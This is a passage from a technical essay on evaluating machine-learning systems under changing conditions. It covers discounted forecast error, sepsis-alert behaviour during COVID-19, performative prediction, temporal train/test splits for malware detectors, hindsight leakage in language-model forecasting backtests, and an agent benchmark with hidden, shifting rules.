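The last column is for a user who has to decide k steps in advance whether to prepare for state 1. One step ahead, the forecast puts the chance of state 1 at either 10% or 90%, which would change what nearly every user does. Ten steps ahead, the chance is either 45% or 55%, and almost every user would do the same thing in both cases. Long preparation makes anticipation more valuable, but it also requires forecasts so far ahead that they may be little better than guesses. The simulations in *Evolution of anticipatory effects mediated by epigenetic changes* are consistent with this. Anticipation evolved when the environment changed at moderate speed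 relative to a generation and some cue predicted the change. If anticipation carried a fitness penalty, it evolved only when the cues were reliable.

The same process shows how much a score depends on the horizon. The sum 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … approaches 4, so the average error over the first n steps is about 0.5 − 2/n when n is large. That is 48% over 100 steps, and it approaches 50% as n grows. Prospective risk averages the error over an infinite future, so by this measure even a learner that knows everything about the process does no better than random guessing.

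De Silva and colleagues therefore suggest discounting the future in such cases. With a discount γ, the error k steps ahead gets a weight of (1 − γ)γ^(k−1). When γ is 0.9, the next step counts for 10% of the score, the one after it for 9%, the third for 8.1%, and so on. Summing the weighted errors gives

0.5 − 0.5 × 0.8(1 − γ) / (1 − 0.8γ)

For γ = 0.9 this is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.08/0.28, or about 35.7%. The same learner would score 17% with a discount of 0.5 and 48% with 0.99. A tester who reports a discounted error therefore also has to report the discount and the lowest achievable error. The discount should reflect how long preparation takes in the real deployment, which would rule out an infinite horizon for almost any system.

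Under test-then-train scoring, the learner's error would stay at 10% indefinitely, because every forecast would be for the next step. To get an error that low, the learner has to know that the process usually switches, since copying the last outcome would be wrong 90% of the time. The response standard can therefore also reward knowledge of a pattern, if the pattern helps predict the next case.

The accuracy of distant forecasts does not always fall to 50%. De Silva and colleagues also give a version in which state 0 persists with probability 0.9 and state 1 with probability 0.5. The process then spends five sixths of its time in state 0, so always predicting 0 is wrong only a sixth of the time. This accuracy comes from knowing how common each state is, and a test of anticipation should give no credit for it.

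Researchers have not agreed on a measure of how well changes in an environment can be anticipated. De Silva and colleagues in the Future Learning Collective conjectured in 2022 that some sequences of change are too complex for any learner to anticipate from finite data. They suggested that the mutual information between past and future could inspire a suitable measure. In the two-state process, the present state carries about half a bit of information about the next state and less than a hundredth of a bit about the state ten steps ahead.

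### A shock without precedent

When COVID-19 reached American hospitals in 2020, many were using the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores patients' risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the model's alerts before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% (953 of 10,159) in the week three weeks before that case to 21% (1,363 of 6,634) in the week three weeks after it. Daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%.

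Part of the rise in the percentage came from hospitals cancelling elective surgery, which left patients who were sicker on average. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new kinds of patient or from higher scores among the usual ones.

Faulting the model for not anticipating this would be unfair, because no hospital records from before the pandemic contained COVID-19. The response standard is the right one here, but the alert counts do not show how well the model met it. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and many of the alerts may have been correct. They note that more than a quarter of patients hospitalized in the first wave needed intensive care or died. Even correct alerts might not have helped much, since hospitals had built their procedures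 around bacterial sepsis.

The response the study records came from people. Nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many alerts, and the university switched the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalization. That interval is the hospital's recovery time, not the model's. A hospital that admitted its first COVID-19 patient weeks after Michigan could have learned from Michigan's experience, so a tester could reasonably have expected it to be better prepared.

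Some preparation is possible without any forecast. *Evolution of Stress Response in the Face of Unreliable Environmental Signals* (Arnoldini, Mostowy and colleagues, 2012) models organisms that can enter a protected state, in which they reproduce more slowly but survive stress better. When a signal preceded every stress but some signals were false, the best strategy was to respond to signals with a probability that increased with their reliability. When stress sometimes came without a signal, the best strategy was to keep part of the population protected all the time. The model measures success by a geometric mean, which multiplies growth rates together, so a single disaster can cancel many good years.

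The equivalent for a hospital is being able to assess and disable an alert system quickly, which Wong and colleagues describe as a responsibility of hospitals that use AI. A tester can require this fallback even for changes nobody could have predicted, and can check it by simulating a sudden change and timing how long staff take to notice and act.

### A forecast that comes true by luck

Suppose an assistant starts refusing late refunds on 1 March because of a bug, and the shop happens to cut its limit the same morning. The assistant makes no mistakes after the change, so a test with only this change would rate it as perfectly prepared.

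The two-state process shows how little evidence of skill a single correct forecast can provide. Knowing the process gives 55% accuracy ten steps ahead, compared with 50% for guessing. If a tester initially thinks a forecaster is equally likely to know the process or be guessing, one correct forecast at that range raises the probability of skill from 50% to about 53%. One step ahead, where knowing the process gives 90% accuracy, a correct forecast raises it to 64%.

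The number of forecasts needed depends just as strongly on the horizon. A tester could ask for eight forecasts, each one step ahead, and require at least seven to be correct. A guesser would pass about 4% of the time and a skilled forecaster about 81%. The tester would need more than 500 forecasts to separate the two about as well at ten steps ahead. A shop that revises its terms once a year will never provide that many cases to forecast, so a claim of foresight there needs evidence from simulated histories or many shops.

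Having many customers doesn't make up for having few changes. If the assistant correctly refuses a hundred refunds after 1 March, those hundred answers all follow from one change and count as one success. The response standard also needs several changes before a tester can generalise about a system, but every customer after a change at least tests whether the system's current rule is right. Luck is a bigger problem when a tester compares many systems. If 120 assistants each picked a month at random for the shop's next change, about ten would pick March, and a tester who looked only at those ten would see what looked like foresight.

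An assistant that forecasts well should still be wrong one time in ten when it gives a 90% chance of new terms, so one failed forecast is weak evidence that it forecasts badly.

### When a prediction changes what it predicts

Both standards get harder to apply when the model influences the outcome. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a forecast of a disease's spread that prompts drastic public health measures. The disease then spreads less, and in hindsight the forecast looks wrong. A tester who scored only accuracy would mark down a forecast that may have saved lives. The bank that Perdomo and colleagues describe has the opposite problem, because its predictions of default help cause defaults.

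The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that such effects make economic forecasting impossible. In *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain how Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied in the 1950s. If the outcome depends continuously on the published prediction, at least one prediction will come true even after everyone has read it. Suppose the share of a road's capacity that drivers fill is 90% minus half the share that a traffic service predicts. If the service predicts 90%, drivers stay away and the road is 45% full, but if it predicts 60%, the road is 60% full.

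A system can thus account for its own influence and remain accurate. But a prediction that comes true after publication isn't necessarily a good one, and *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) asks whether predictors that both shape the data and match it are valuable. In one example in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), retraining even converges to the model with the highest possible loss after deployment.

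Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, separate two ways in which a new model θ can achieve a low loss. Let D(φ) be the distribution under the current model φ, and let R(φ, θ) be the loss of θ on that distribution. Then

PR(θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)]

PR(θ) is the loss of θ after its own deployment. The part outside the brackets measures learning, which is how well the new model predicts the world as it is now. The part inside measures steering, which is how much the loss changes because deploying the model changes the world.

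In Perdomo and colleagues' biased coin example, with both strengths again set at 0.2, retraining converges to θ = 0.25, while the loss is lowest at θ = 0.33. The probabilities below are for heads when the observed feature favours heads, and the losses are average squared errors.

| Model | Predicted chance | Actual chance after deployment | Loss on the coin that retraining leaves | Loss after its own deployment |
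|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| θ = 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.194 | 0.183 |

The model with θ = 0.33 predicts the existing coin less accurately than the model with θ = 0.25, and its predictions are still too high after they have changed the coin. Its loss is lower because its exaggerated predictions make the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. The model with θ = 0.25 correctly anticipates its own effect and does not lower its loss by exaggerating. A system is steering rather than anticipating when it does better because its predictions change the outcome, not because they describe it more accurately.

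A tester can measure the two parts separately. First, the new model runs silently while the old one remains in use, which gives the new model's loss on the current distribution. Then the developer deploys the new model to a random group of users and keeps the old one for the rest, so that other changes in the world affect both groups alike. The steering term is the gap between the new model's silent loss and its deployed loss, after allowing for those other changes. Its sign doesn't show whether the steering is harmful. For the bank, the tester would have to check how many borrowers defaulted, since prediction error can be low even when the steering ruins them.

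Choosing the groups takes care when users influence one another. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a worst case in which the people in the sample fulfil a model's predictions while the wider population defies them. In that case, an app might look accurate among its existing users and then fail with new ones. The paper also proves that there is a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

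Many systems have too little influence for the choice of standard to matter. Hardt and colleagues define a firm's performative power as the largest average change in people's data that the firm could cause through any action available to it. When this power is low, training on existing data gets close to the best achievable result. In their model of competing firms, even two firms offering perfect substitutes can each end up with no performative power. A tester should therefore estimate a system's influence first and reserve the two-part measurement for influential systems, such as a dominant platform's recommender.

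### Using a forecast without relying on it

Many deployed systems will have some evidence about what is coming but not enough to depend on. Rakhlin and Sridharan (2012), in *Online Learning with Predictable Sequences*, designed methods for this situation, known as optimistic online learning. At each step t the learner chooses an action, and the world then reveals a list of numbers, xₜ, that determines what each action would have cost. Before choosing, the learner has a forecast Mₜ of that list. The forecast can be the previous list, an average of past lists, or the list from the same season last year. One of the methods works as follows:

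1. The learner keeps a base position, which it updates using only costs that it has seen.
2. Before acting, it takes a temporary step from that position, as if the forecast were true.
3. It acts, sees the real costs, and updates the base position from where it stood before the temporary step.

Because the forecast never enters the base position, a bad forecast spoils one action and does not build up into lasting damage. For a learning rate η, which sets the size of the steps, Rakhlin and Sridharan prove that

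regret ≤ R²/η + (η/2) × Σ‖xₜ − Mₜ‖²

R reflects the size of the space of possible actions, and the sum adds up the squared errors of the forecasts. With the best choice of η, as *Optimization, Learning, and Games with Predictable Sequences* (2013) notes, the bound becomes

R × √(2 × Σ‖xₜ − Mₜ‖²)

Suppose that R is 1, the cost lists always have size 1, and the learner takes 10,000 steps.

| Forecast | Size of error at each step | Bound on regret |
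|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly wrong | 0.1 | 14 |
| None (M = 0) | 1 | 141 |
| Always the exact opposite of the truth | 2 | 283 |

A good forecast removes most of the possible regret, and the worst forecast only doubles it. If a forecast is sometimes perfect and sometimes the exact opposite of the truth, using it lowers the regret bound as long as it is wrong less than a quarter of the time. The learner doesn't need to know the total forecast error in advance, because it can adjust η as it goes, though this makes the constant in the bound slightly worse.

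In a changing environment, the guarantee is weaker than it looks because it covers only static regret, which can be zero even for an assistant that never adapts. An evaluation modelled on the bound should instead measure dynamic regret, which this theorem does not bound. The theorem also assumes that the learner finds out the loss every action would have produced, and the refund assistant does not. Rakhlin and Sridharan extend the method to such cases, but forecast errors then add much more to the bound, by a factor that grows with the square of the number of dimensions in the action.

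Evaluators can borrow the practice of testing with good and bad forecasts. A tester could run the refund assistant three times: once with a note that correctly says the limit will drop to fourteen days on 1 March, once with the same change but no note, and once with the note but no change. The table shows how many of the next hundred twenty-day requests each of three imaginary assistants would get wrong. An assistant needs three rejections to learn the new limit without a note, but only one if a note has already suggested it.

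| Assistant | True note | No note | False note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the note | 0 | 3 | 100 |
| Ignores the note | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Submits the first request to test the note | 1 | 3 | 0 |

When the note is false, the obedient assistant refuses a hundred valid requests and gets no evidence of the error, because it never submits one. A test that used only true notes would rank it first. If all mistakes are equally bad, obeying beats testing only when more than 99% of notes are true. The tester should report all three results along with the accuracy of the notes, so that a shop can choose an assistant based on how often its own notices are wrong.

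## Telling a failure to adapt from harder data and from leaked hindsight

A model's accuracy can fall because the model hasn't kept up with a change, or because the newer cases are harder for any model. If the refund assistant makes more mistakes in January than in November, the shop may have changed its terms, or customers may be returning gifts without receipts, which would be harder to handle even with fully up-to-date terms. Iovine and colleagues call these causes adaptation lag and intrinsic difficulty. They point out that comparing accuracy on the training period with accuracy on later periods mixes the two.

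The test itself can also cause accuracy to fall. If a model has already seen the answers to older questions but not newer ones, it scores lower on the newer ones, even if they are no harder and the world hasn't changed.

### Comparing an old model with a newly trained one

Let A(t, u) be the accuracy at time u of a model trained at time t. These values form a matrix much like Holzinger and Colletti's. On its diagonal, A(u, u) is the accuracy of a model trained on data from the same period as the test, which Iovine and colleagues use as the oracle for that period. Any drop in accuracy then splits into two parts:

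A(t, t) − A(t, u) = [A(t, t) − A(u, u)] + [A(u, u) − A(t, u)]

The left-hand bracket measures how much harder period u is, even for a model with current training data. The right-hand bracket measures how much worse a model does because its training data is old.

Suppose a model gets 90% right in the year it was trained, 76% a year later and 63% the year after that, while oracles for the two later years get 80% and 70%.

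| Years after training | Old model | Oracle | Total drop | From harder data | From old training data | Old model ÷ oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 80% | 14 points | 10 points | 4 points | 0.95 |
| 2 | 63% | 70% | 27 points | 20 points | 7 points | 0.90 |

The last column is the Temporal Transfer Ratio, the first of four measures that Iovine and colleagues define:

g(t, u) = A(t, u) / A(u, u)

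Values above 1 count as 1. The Temporal Adaptation Score combines several periods by dividing the old model's average accuracy by the oracles' average accuracy. Here it is 0.695/0.75, or about 0.93, so the old model has 93% of the accuracy that current training data would have given it, although its accuracy has fallen by almost a third.

The Stability Horizon is the largest number of periods h for which g(t, t + h) is at least some threshold δ. If δ is 0.92, the example model has a horizon of one year. If δ is 0.85, the horizon is at least two years, and the tester would need more data to measure its full length.

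The Drift Horizon is meant to detect when a decline becomes evident. It keeps a running total that starts at zero:

Sₕ = max(0, Sₕ₋₁ + |A(t, t + h) − A(t, t)| − ε)

ε is an allowance for random fluctuation, and the horizon is the first h at which Sₕ exceeds a threshold λ. With ε at 0.02 and λ at 0.15, the total is 0.12 after one year and 0.37 after two, so the Drift Horizon is two years.

### Satellite images and yearbook portraits

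Iovine and colleagues applied the measures to two of the Wild-Time datasets. The table gives their results for satellite images. The "same period" and "later" columns give average accuracy on the training period and on the years after it, respectively.

| Method | Same period | Later | Adaptation Score | Stability Horizon | Drift Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 32.8% | 21.3% | 63.4% | 2.9 years | 6.1 years |
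| Fine-tuning | 32.5% | 27.1% | 75.9% | 5.1 years | 6.4 years |
| Ordinary training | 31.9% | 25.7% | 74.6% | 4.5 years | 6.7 years |
| CORAL | 30.9% | 24.8% | 74.2% | 4.9 years | 6.5 years |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 30.8% | 26.8% | 80.1% | 4.8 years | 6.0 years |
| A-GEM | 16.2% | 6.9% | 42.9% | 1.7 years | 6.3 years |

MoCo here refers to a pipeline that Iovine and colleagues designed to adapt better over time by joining a pretrained image encoder to learners built for data streams. It has the highest accuracy on its training period but later keeps only 63.4% of the oracle's accuracy. Synaptic Intelligence, a continual learning method that limits changes to parameters that mattered for earlier data, starts two points lower and keeps 80.1%. A developer who looked only at accuracy on the training period would choose MoCo, which would be the worse choice within about three years.

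On the yearbook portraits, the same MoCo pipeline did best, with an Adaptation Score of 97.8% and the highest accuracy on later years. The model from around 1970 got about 99% right on its own period and 77% on later ones. Its Adaptation Score was about 90%, so the oracles for the later years must have averaged roughly 86%. The 22-point drop therefore overstates the model's failure to generalise, because about 13 points came from portraits that were harder even for current models and about 9 from the model's age.

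Iovine and colleagues suggest that portraits became harder to classify as appearances grew more varied. They plotted the features a network extracts from the pictures. The clusters for male and female students were well separated in 1955–1964 but overlapped increasingly in later decades. The plot is weaker evidence than the oracle comparison, because clusters can also overlap when the features suit older pictures better than newer ones.

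### Problems with the four measures

The Adaptation Score evaluates a model frozen at time t, so it measures how well the model lasts. In the earlier example of 100 tasks with a change after the 50th, the frozen system got 50% right under the new conditions and the oracle got 70%, for a score of 0.71. If the tester also froze the adapting system at task 50, it would still get about 30% right and score 0.43. When allowed to keep learning, it got 67.5% right on the last 40 tasks, or 0.96 of the oracle's accuracy. The ratio is sensible, but it measures adaptation only if the numerator is the accuracy of a system that kept learning up to time u.

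Most of the continual learning methods in the table do update from year to year, but this learning raises the diagonal of the matrix, which is the denominator of the score. Each method is compared with its own oracle, so a method that learns each new year well is measured against a higher accuracy. Fine-tuning is more accurate than Synaptic Intelligence both on the training period and later, yet its Adaptation Score is more than four points lower. On the portraits, CORAL was almost five points less accurate than fine-tuning on later years but scored slightly higher. Dividing every method's accuracy by that of one shared oracle, preferably the best available, would remove this effect.

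Even the best of these oracles may be weak. Ordinary training reached 58.1% on satellite images in Wild-Time's main protocol, which used fourteen years of training data, but only 31.9% here, where each model learned from a single year. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but a model trained on so little data is clearly not the best achievable. Wild-Time's hospital readmissions are a more extreme case, because the model trained on data from all periods did worse on later patients than the model trained only on the past. The past-only model's ratio is 1.07, which the scoring rule would cut to 1, so a tester would see perfect durability when the reference model had done badly. Reporting the uncut ratio would show that the reference model was the weaker of the two.

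The Drift Horizon uses raw accuracy, so it doesn't correct for the difficulty of the data. In the worked example, a model that matched the oracles, at 80% and 70%, would have a Drift Horizon of two years, the same as the old model. The formula also uses the absolute value of each change in accuracy, so steady improvement eventually counts as drift. And a model can appear stable because it has little accuracy to lose. A-GEM is by far the worst method on satellite images, but its Drift Horizon is about the same as the other methods'.

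The similar horizons of around six years are more likely due to the design of the test than to the common limit on adaptation that Iovine and colleagues infer. They could follow each model for at most six years, and they recorded a 7 whenever the threshold wasn't crossed. For fine-tuning, eight of the ten values are 7s, so the average of 6.4 years mostly reflects how long the researchers could follow the models.

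They also chose the thresholds by hand. For satellite images δ was 0.6, so a model counted as reliable while it kept at least 60% of the oracle's accuracy, which here can mean getting fewer than one image in five right. The formula for the Drift Horizon doesn't depend on the number of test images, though they describe the horizon as marking a statistically significant decline. The Stability Horizon is the last period in which the ratio is high enough, so a model that fails for four years and recovers in the fifth gets a horizon of at least five.

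The oracle comparison is still just as useful, but a tester should publish the whole matrix so that readers can recompute the scores with other thresholds or another reference.

### Estimating current error from a few recent cases

The matrix and the oracles on its diagonal are available only in hindsight, but a developer running a model needs to estimate how often it is wrong now, from the few recent answers that someone has checked. Using only the latest answers may make the estimate mostly noise, while including older ones may make it out of date.

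Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, choose the window from the data:

1. For every window length, they average the model's loss over that many recent periods.
2. They compute a noise allowance for each average, which shrinks as the number of cases grows.
3. They compare each window's average with those of all shorter windows. If two averages differ by more than both noise allowances combined, the excess is evidence that the longer window includes outdated data, and the largest excess serves as an estimate of bias.
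4. They choose the window with the smallest sum of estimated bias and noise allowance.

Suppose the shop checks 50 of its assistant's answers each week. The error rate was 5% until the terms changed three weeks ago, and has been 40% since. The table uses the settings from Han and colleagues' experiments and leaves out chance variation in the averages.

| Window | Answers | Average error | Estimated bias | Noise allowance | Sum |
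|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 150 | 40% | 0 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| 5 weeks | 250 | 26% | 0 points | 7 points | 7 points |
| 12 weeks | 600 | 14% | 13 points | 3 points | 16 points |

The method rules out the twelve-week window, which would have hidden most of the problem. It selects five weeks, with an error rate of 26%, over three weeks, with 40%, because the gap between the two rates is within the noise allowances. If the shop checked 200 answers a week, the method would select four weeks and give an error rate of 31%. A shop that knows the date of the change should just use the answers since then.

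Han and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the method's error is of the same order as the smallest sum of bias and noise that any window could give, apart from a logarithmic factor. The method does not need the rate of change as an input. They also show that if the true average drifts by up to Δ per period and each period supplies one case, the best window is about Δ^(−2/3) periods long and the error is about Δ^(1/3). Ignoring constants, a drift of 0.001 per period gives a best window of 100 periods and an error of 0.1. The lasting regret of a system in a steadily changing environment also scales with the cube root of the drift, for much the same reason.

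The method can also compare two models by averaging the difference between their losses on the same cases. This difference is often more useful than either error rate alone, because difficulty that affects both models equally cancels out. If the old assistant and a retrained candidate do equally badly on gift returns, the difference between their losses on those cases is zero. To choose among many models, Han and colleagues run a knockout tournament of these comparisons.

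The tournament was tested on two real datasets: a weekly estimate of the share of machine-learning papers about deep learning, which drifts slowly, and the price of apartments in Dubai over 192 months, which moved more abruptly. The figures are average errors, and those for the share of papers are multiplied by 1,000.

| Data | Adaptive window | 1 period | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
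| Papers | 2.4 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Apartments | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.069 | 0.071 | 0.091 | 0.095 |

The adaptive method avoided the worst choices on both datasets, though it was not the best on either. A fixed window of 16 periods did equally well, but a developer would not have known to pick 16 in advance. Han and colleagues note that their method does not use seasons or trends. It could not detect, for instance, that last January's answers are more relevant to this January than October's are. Like test-then-train scoring, it also depends on correct labels arriving soon.

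### Why training data must come before test data

All of these comparisons assume that the old model was trained only on data from before the test period. Many published tests don't meet this condition because researchers shuffle their data before dividing it into training and test sets, so the model learns from cases that come later than the ones it has to classify.

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much leaked hindsight matters for programs that detect malicious Android apps, using 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. Under the usual method, ten-fold cross-validation, each tenth of the shuffled apps serves in turn as the test set and the rest as training data. Malware comes in families of close variants, so nearly every family in the test set also has a member in the training set. A detector in use has no earlier examples of a new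 family to learn from. A longer study with the same title (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) extended the data to 259,230 apps and the period to 2018. In the time-ordered tests, the detectors trained on apps from 2014 and were tested only on later ones.

| Study | Detector | Shuffled | In time order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendlebury and colleagues | Drebin | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Pendlebury and colleagues | MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 |
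| Kan and colleagues | Drebin | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Kan and colleagues | DeepDrebin | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The scores are F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged apps that are malware) and recall (the share of malware that the detector flags).

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) argues that shuffled and time-ordered splits measure different things, and that only the time-ordered result matters for deployment. The shuffled score still has some use as a rough oracle, because it estimates how well a detector would do if conditions stopped changing. Researchers are wrong to present it as a prediction of performance in use.

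Putting the training data first is one of three rules in TESSERACT. The second requires malware and harmless apps in each test period to date from the same months. Otherwise a detector can learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by the version of Android's programming interface they use. Breaking this rule raised Drebin's score from 0.58 to 0.77 in the earlier study but lowered it from 0.47 to 0.30 in the later one.

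The third rule is that the share of malware in the test must match the share in the wild. Consider a detector that catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 2% of harmless apps. If 10% of apps are malware, its F1 is 0.81. If the share drops to 5%, F1 falls to 0.73, although the detector treats every kind of app as before. A tester who saw only the falling score could mistake this label shift for a failure to keep up with new malware. The right share also changes over time, and *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) warns that the 10% estimate may no longer hold.

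To summarise a whole test period, Pendlebury and colleagues propose the Area Under Time, which is close to a plain average of the monthly scores:

AUT = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2

f(k) is the score in month k, N is the number of months, and the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. Over two years, a neural network that used Drebin's inputs reached 0.64, against 0.58 for Drebin and 0.32 for MaMaDroid. By the best scores in the original papers, MaMaDroid would have come first. On shuffled data the network and Drebin looked about equal.

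The network lost its lead in the later study, where the same design (DeepDrebin) scored 0.36 against Drebin's 0.47 with four test years and a reduced set of inputs. A single dividing date between past and future can favour a method by luck, so *Beyond the TESSERACT* recommends repeating the test while moving that date forward. Holzinger and Colletti's drift matrix does this for every date.

Even when the data are in the correct time order, the Area Under Time cannot separate a failure to adapt from harder data, because it includes no comparison with an oracle. *AsmRAG* (2026), which introduces a malware detector of that name, divides a test period from June 2023 to December 2024 into four parts. Between the first part and the last, F1 fell from 0.948 to 0.905 for EMBER, an older detector, and from 0.968 to 0.951 for AsmRAG. The paper attributes the declines to concept drift, but later malware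 may also have been harder to recognise. AsmRAG's smaller decline on the same samples is better evidence that it is more durable than EMBER.

### How a test on past events leaks its answers

Researchers can sort a collection of apps by date, but they can't do the same with the training data of a finished language model. If they ask a model in 2026 to forecast the winner of the 2024 US presidential election as though it were early 2024, the model may reproduce the answer from its training data. This kind of test, called a backtest, is tempting because researchers don't have to wait for events to happen.

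Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe several ways backtests leak, some of which don't involve memory. One is the choice of questions. Suppose someone in 2021 asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher uses the question in a backtest in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the only answer that could already be known is "no", and a model that knows the date of the test can work this out. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset by Halawi and colleagues, and at least 10% in one by Tao and colleagues. They propose keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

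Questions written afterwards from news reports have a related weakness, because news rarely covers what didn't happen. One such question, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand, was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024.

Search tools also leak hindsight. Many forecasting systems look up articles, and testers restrict the search to dates before the event. But websites update old pages without changing the date, and search engines rank old pages using what is known now. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results featured the city's virology institute, which became internationally famous only with the pandemic. Filtering out articles with obvious hindsight removes some of the leakage but doesn't fix the ranking. To fix the ranking, the tester needs a search method that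 has no learned associations or one built no later than the forecast date.

A model's stated training cutoff is also not fully reliable. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for a version of GPT-4o, and the model normally denied knowing of later events. When told its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month. It may have guessed, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October, and Paleka and colleagues don't present this as proof. They recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the cutoff, or using only events after the model's release. For finance, *The New Quant* (2025) recommends similar gaps, as well as filtering training texts by publication date and requiring explanations to cite only evidence available at the time of the decision.

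Systems that learn during the backtest create one more leak. If a system learns the result of a presidential election and then has to forecast the primaries that preceded it, the result reveals the answer. Putting the events in date order prevents this, but the system then always knows everything up to the previous event, so the test covers only short horizons.

### Measuring how much leakage adds to a score

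The standard check for leakage compares a model's forecasts for events before and after its training cutoff. Much better performance on the earlier events suggests that the model's training data included their outcomes. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that models can fail this check without any leakage. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models on ForecastBench questions that were settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the answers could not have been in the training data. They then split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half.

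The scores measured improvement over a forecast by the human crowd, which partly allows for differences in difficulty. Zhang and Stadie attribute the pattern to recency, since a model legitimately knows more about the months around its cutoff and its knowledge gets staler as time passes. The accuracy matrix tracks the same decay. Leakage before the cutoff makes the decay look worse than it is, because the model seems to lose a skill it never had.

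They also prove that forecasts and outcomes alone can't separate leakage from skill and recency. For any set of scores before the cutoff, the error without leakage could equal the measured error or be much higher, and adding more questions doesn't narrow this range. Similar scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out leakage either, since it could be hiding weaker performance on the earlier questions.

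Even partial leakage can remove most of a forecast's error. Suppose that, without leakage, a model would give a 30% chance to an event that then happened. Its squared error would be 0.7², or 0.49. If a faint memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 65%, the error drops by three quarters, to about 0.12. In general, leakage that moves a forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome removes a fraction w(2 − w) of the squared error. For a given w, the absolute reduction is largest for surprising events, which are the most needed in a test of anticipation.

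To check their methods against a known answer, Zhang and Stadie further trained two copies of a language model on 95 million tokens of text. One copy's text included reports of how 988 forecasting questions had turned out, and the other's had the same reports with the outcomes removed. The copy trained with outcomes had a squared error about 0.01 lower after one report per question, and 0.063 lower after 64. On questions without reports, the two copies did equally well. The copy trained without outcomes still forecast better than the original model on the topics its reports covered, so training on recent news has a legitimate benefit that a tester shouldn't subtract when correcting for leaked outcomes.

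A tester can estimate leakage using information from outside the backtest. One option is a reliable cutoff date. Without leakage, a model's knowledge should fade smoothly with time, whereas memory of outcomes ends at the cutoff, so a sudden jump in error there suggests leakage. The other option is a second model that can't have seen the answers but whose performance would otherwise change with time in the same way. The tester subtracts the second model's before-and-after difference from that of the model under test to estimate the leakage. The result depends on how well the two models match. When Zhang and Stadie used GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is too weak to show much benefit from recency, the estimate for one model rose to 0.055, but with a better-matched control it was not significantly above zero.

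Among recent models, the researchers found one clear signal. GPT-5.5's advantage over archived forecasts by related models dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, though only 60 questions came from before the cutoff. Five other models with suspicious gaps showed no significant leakage when compared with the matched control. But these tests could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 to 0.10, and in the experiment with the two copies, sixteen reports per question had an effect of only about 0.04. A backtest can therefore pass these tests and still contain enough leakage to change the ranking of two models with close scores.

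The archived forecasts did not have this problem because the models made them before the events happened. Paleka and colleagues regard such live testing as the gold standard, but testing how well a model anticipates changes a year away takes a year, and by then developers may have replaced the model.

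## Testing language-model agents in environments that change

Testers who build their own environment can change it at any time instead of waiting for real events. They also know the right answers before and after each change, and a newly invented change cannot have appeared in a model's training data. However, the changes they choose may not resemble the ones that agents encounter in use. Several benchmarks published in 2026 test language-model agents this way.

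### Hidden rules and self-chosen probes

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) contains 256 decision problems set in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing. In one, the agent plays a production planner who chooses one of four actions for each work order. The actions, from mildest to strongest, are keeping the current sequence, moving the order within its production line, authorising overtime, and sending the order to another line. Each case comes with eight numbers, such as the labour hours remaining and the trend in the line's hourly output. Only three of them matter, and the agent has to work out which.

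A hidden rule turns those three numbers into a score between −1 and 1. The mildest action is best when the score is below −0.5, and the strongest is best when it is above 0.5. The other two cover the ranges in between, split at 0. The agent knows the rule belongs to one of four families, but not which one. The rule may add up weighted factors, require every condition to hold, require at least one to hold, or check the factors in order of priority.

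An episode runs as follows:

1. The agent may send up to 16 probes, which are cases of its own design. For each one, the environment returns the payoff of all four actions.
2. The agent receives a batch of eight cases, chooses an action for each, and learns the payoffs of its choices.
3. The environment deletes those cases and choices from the agent's context but leaves the payoffs. The agent also keeps the results of its probes.
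4. These steps repeat until the agent has completed 12 batches, or 96 cases. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes without notice.

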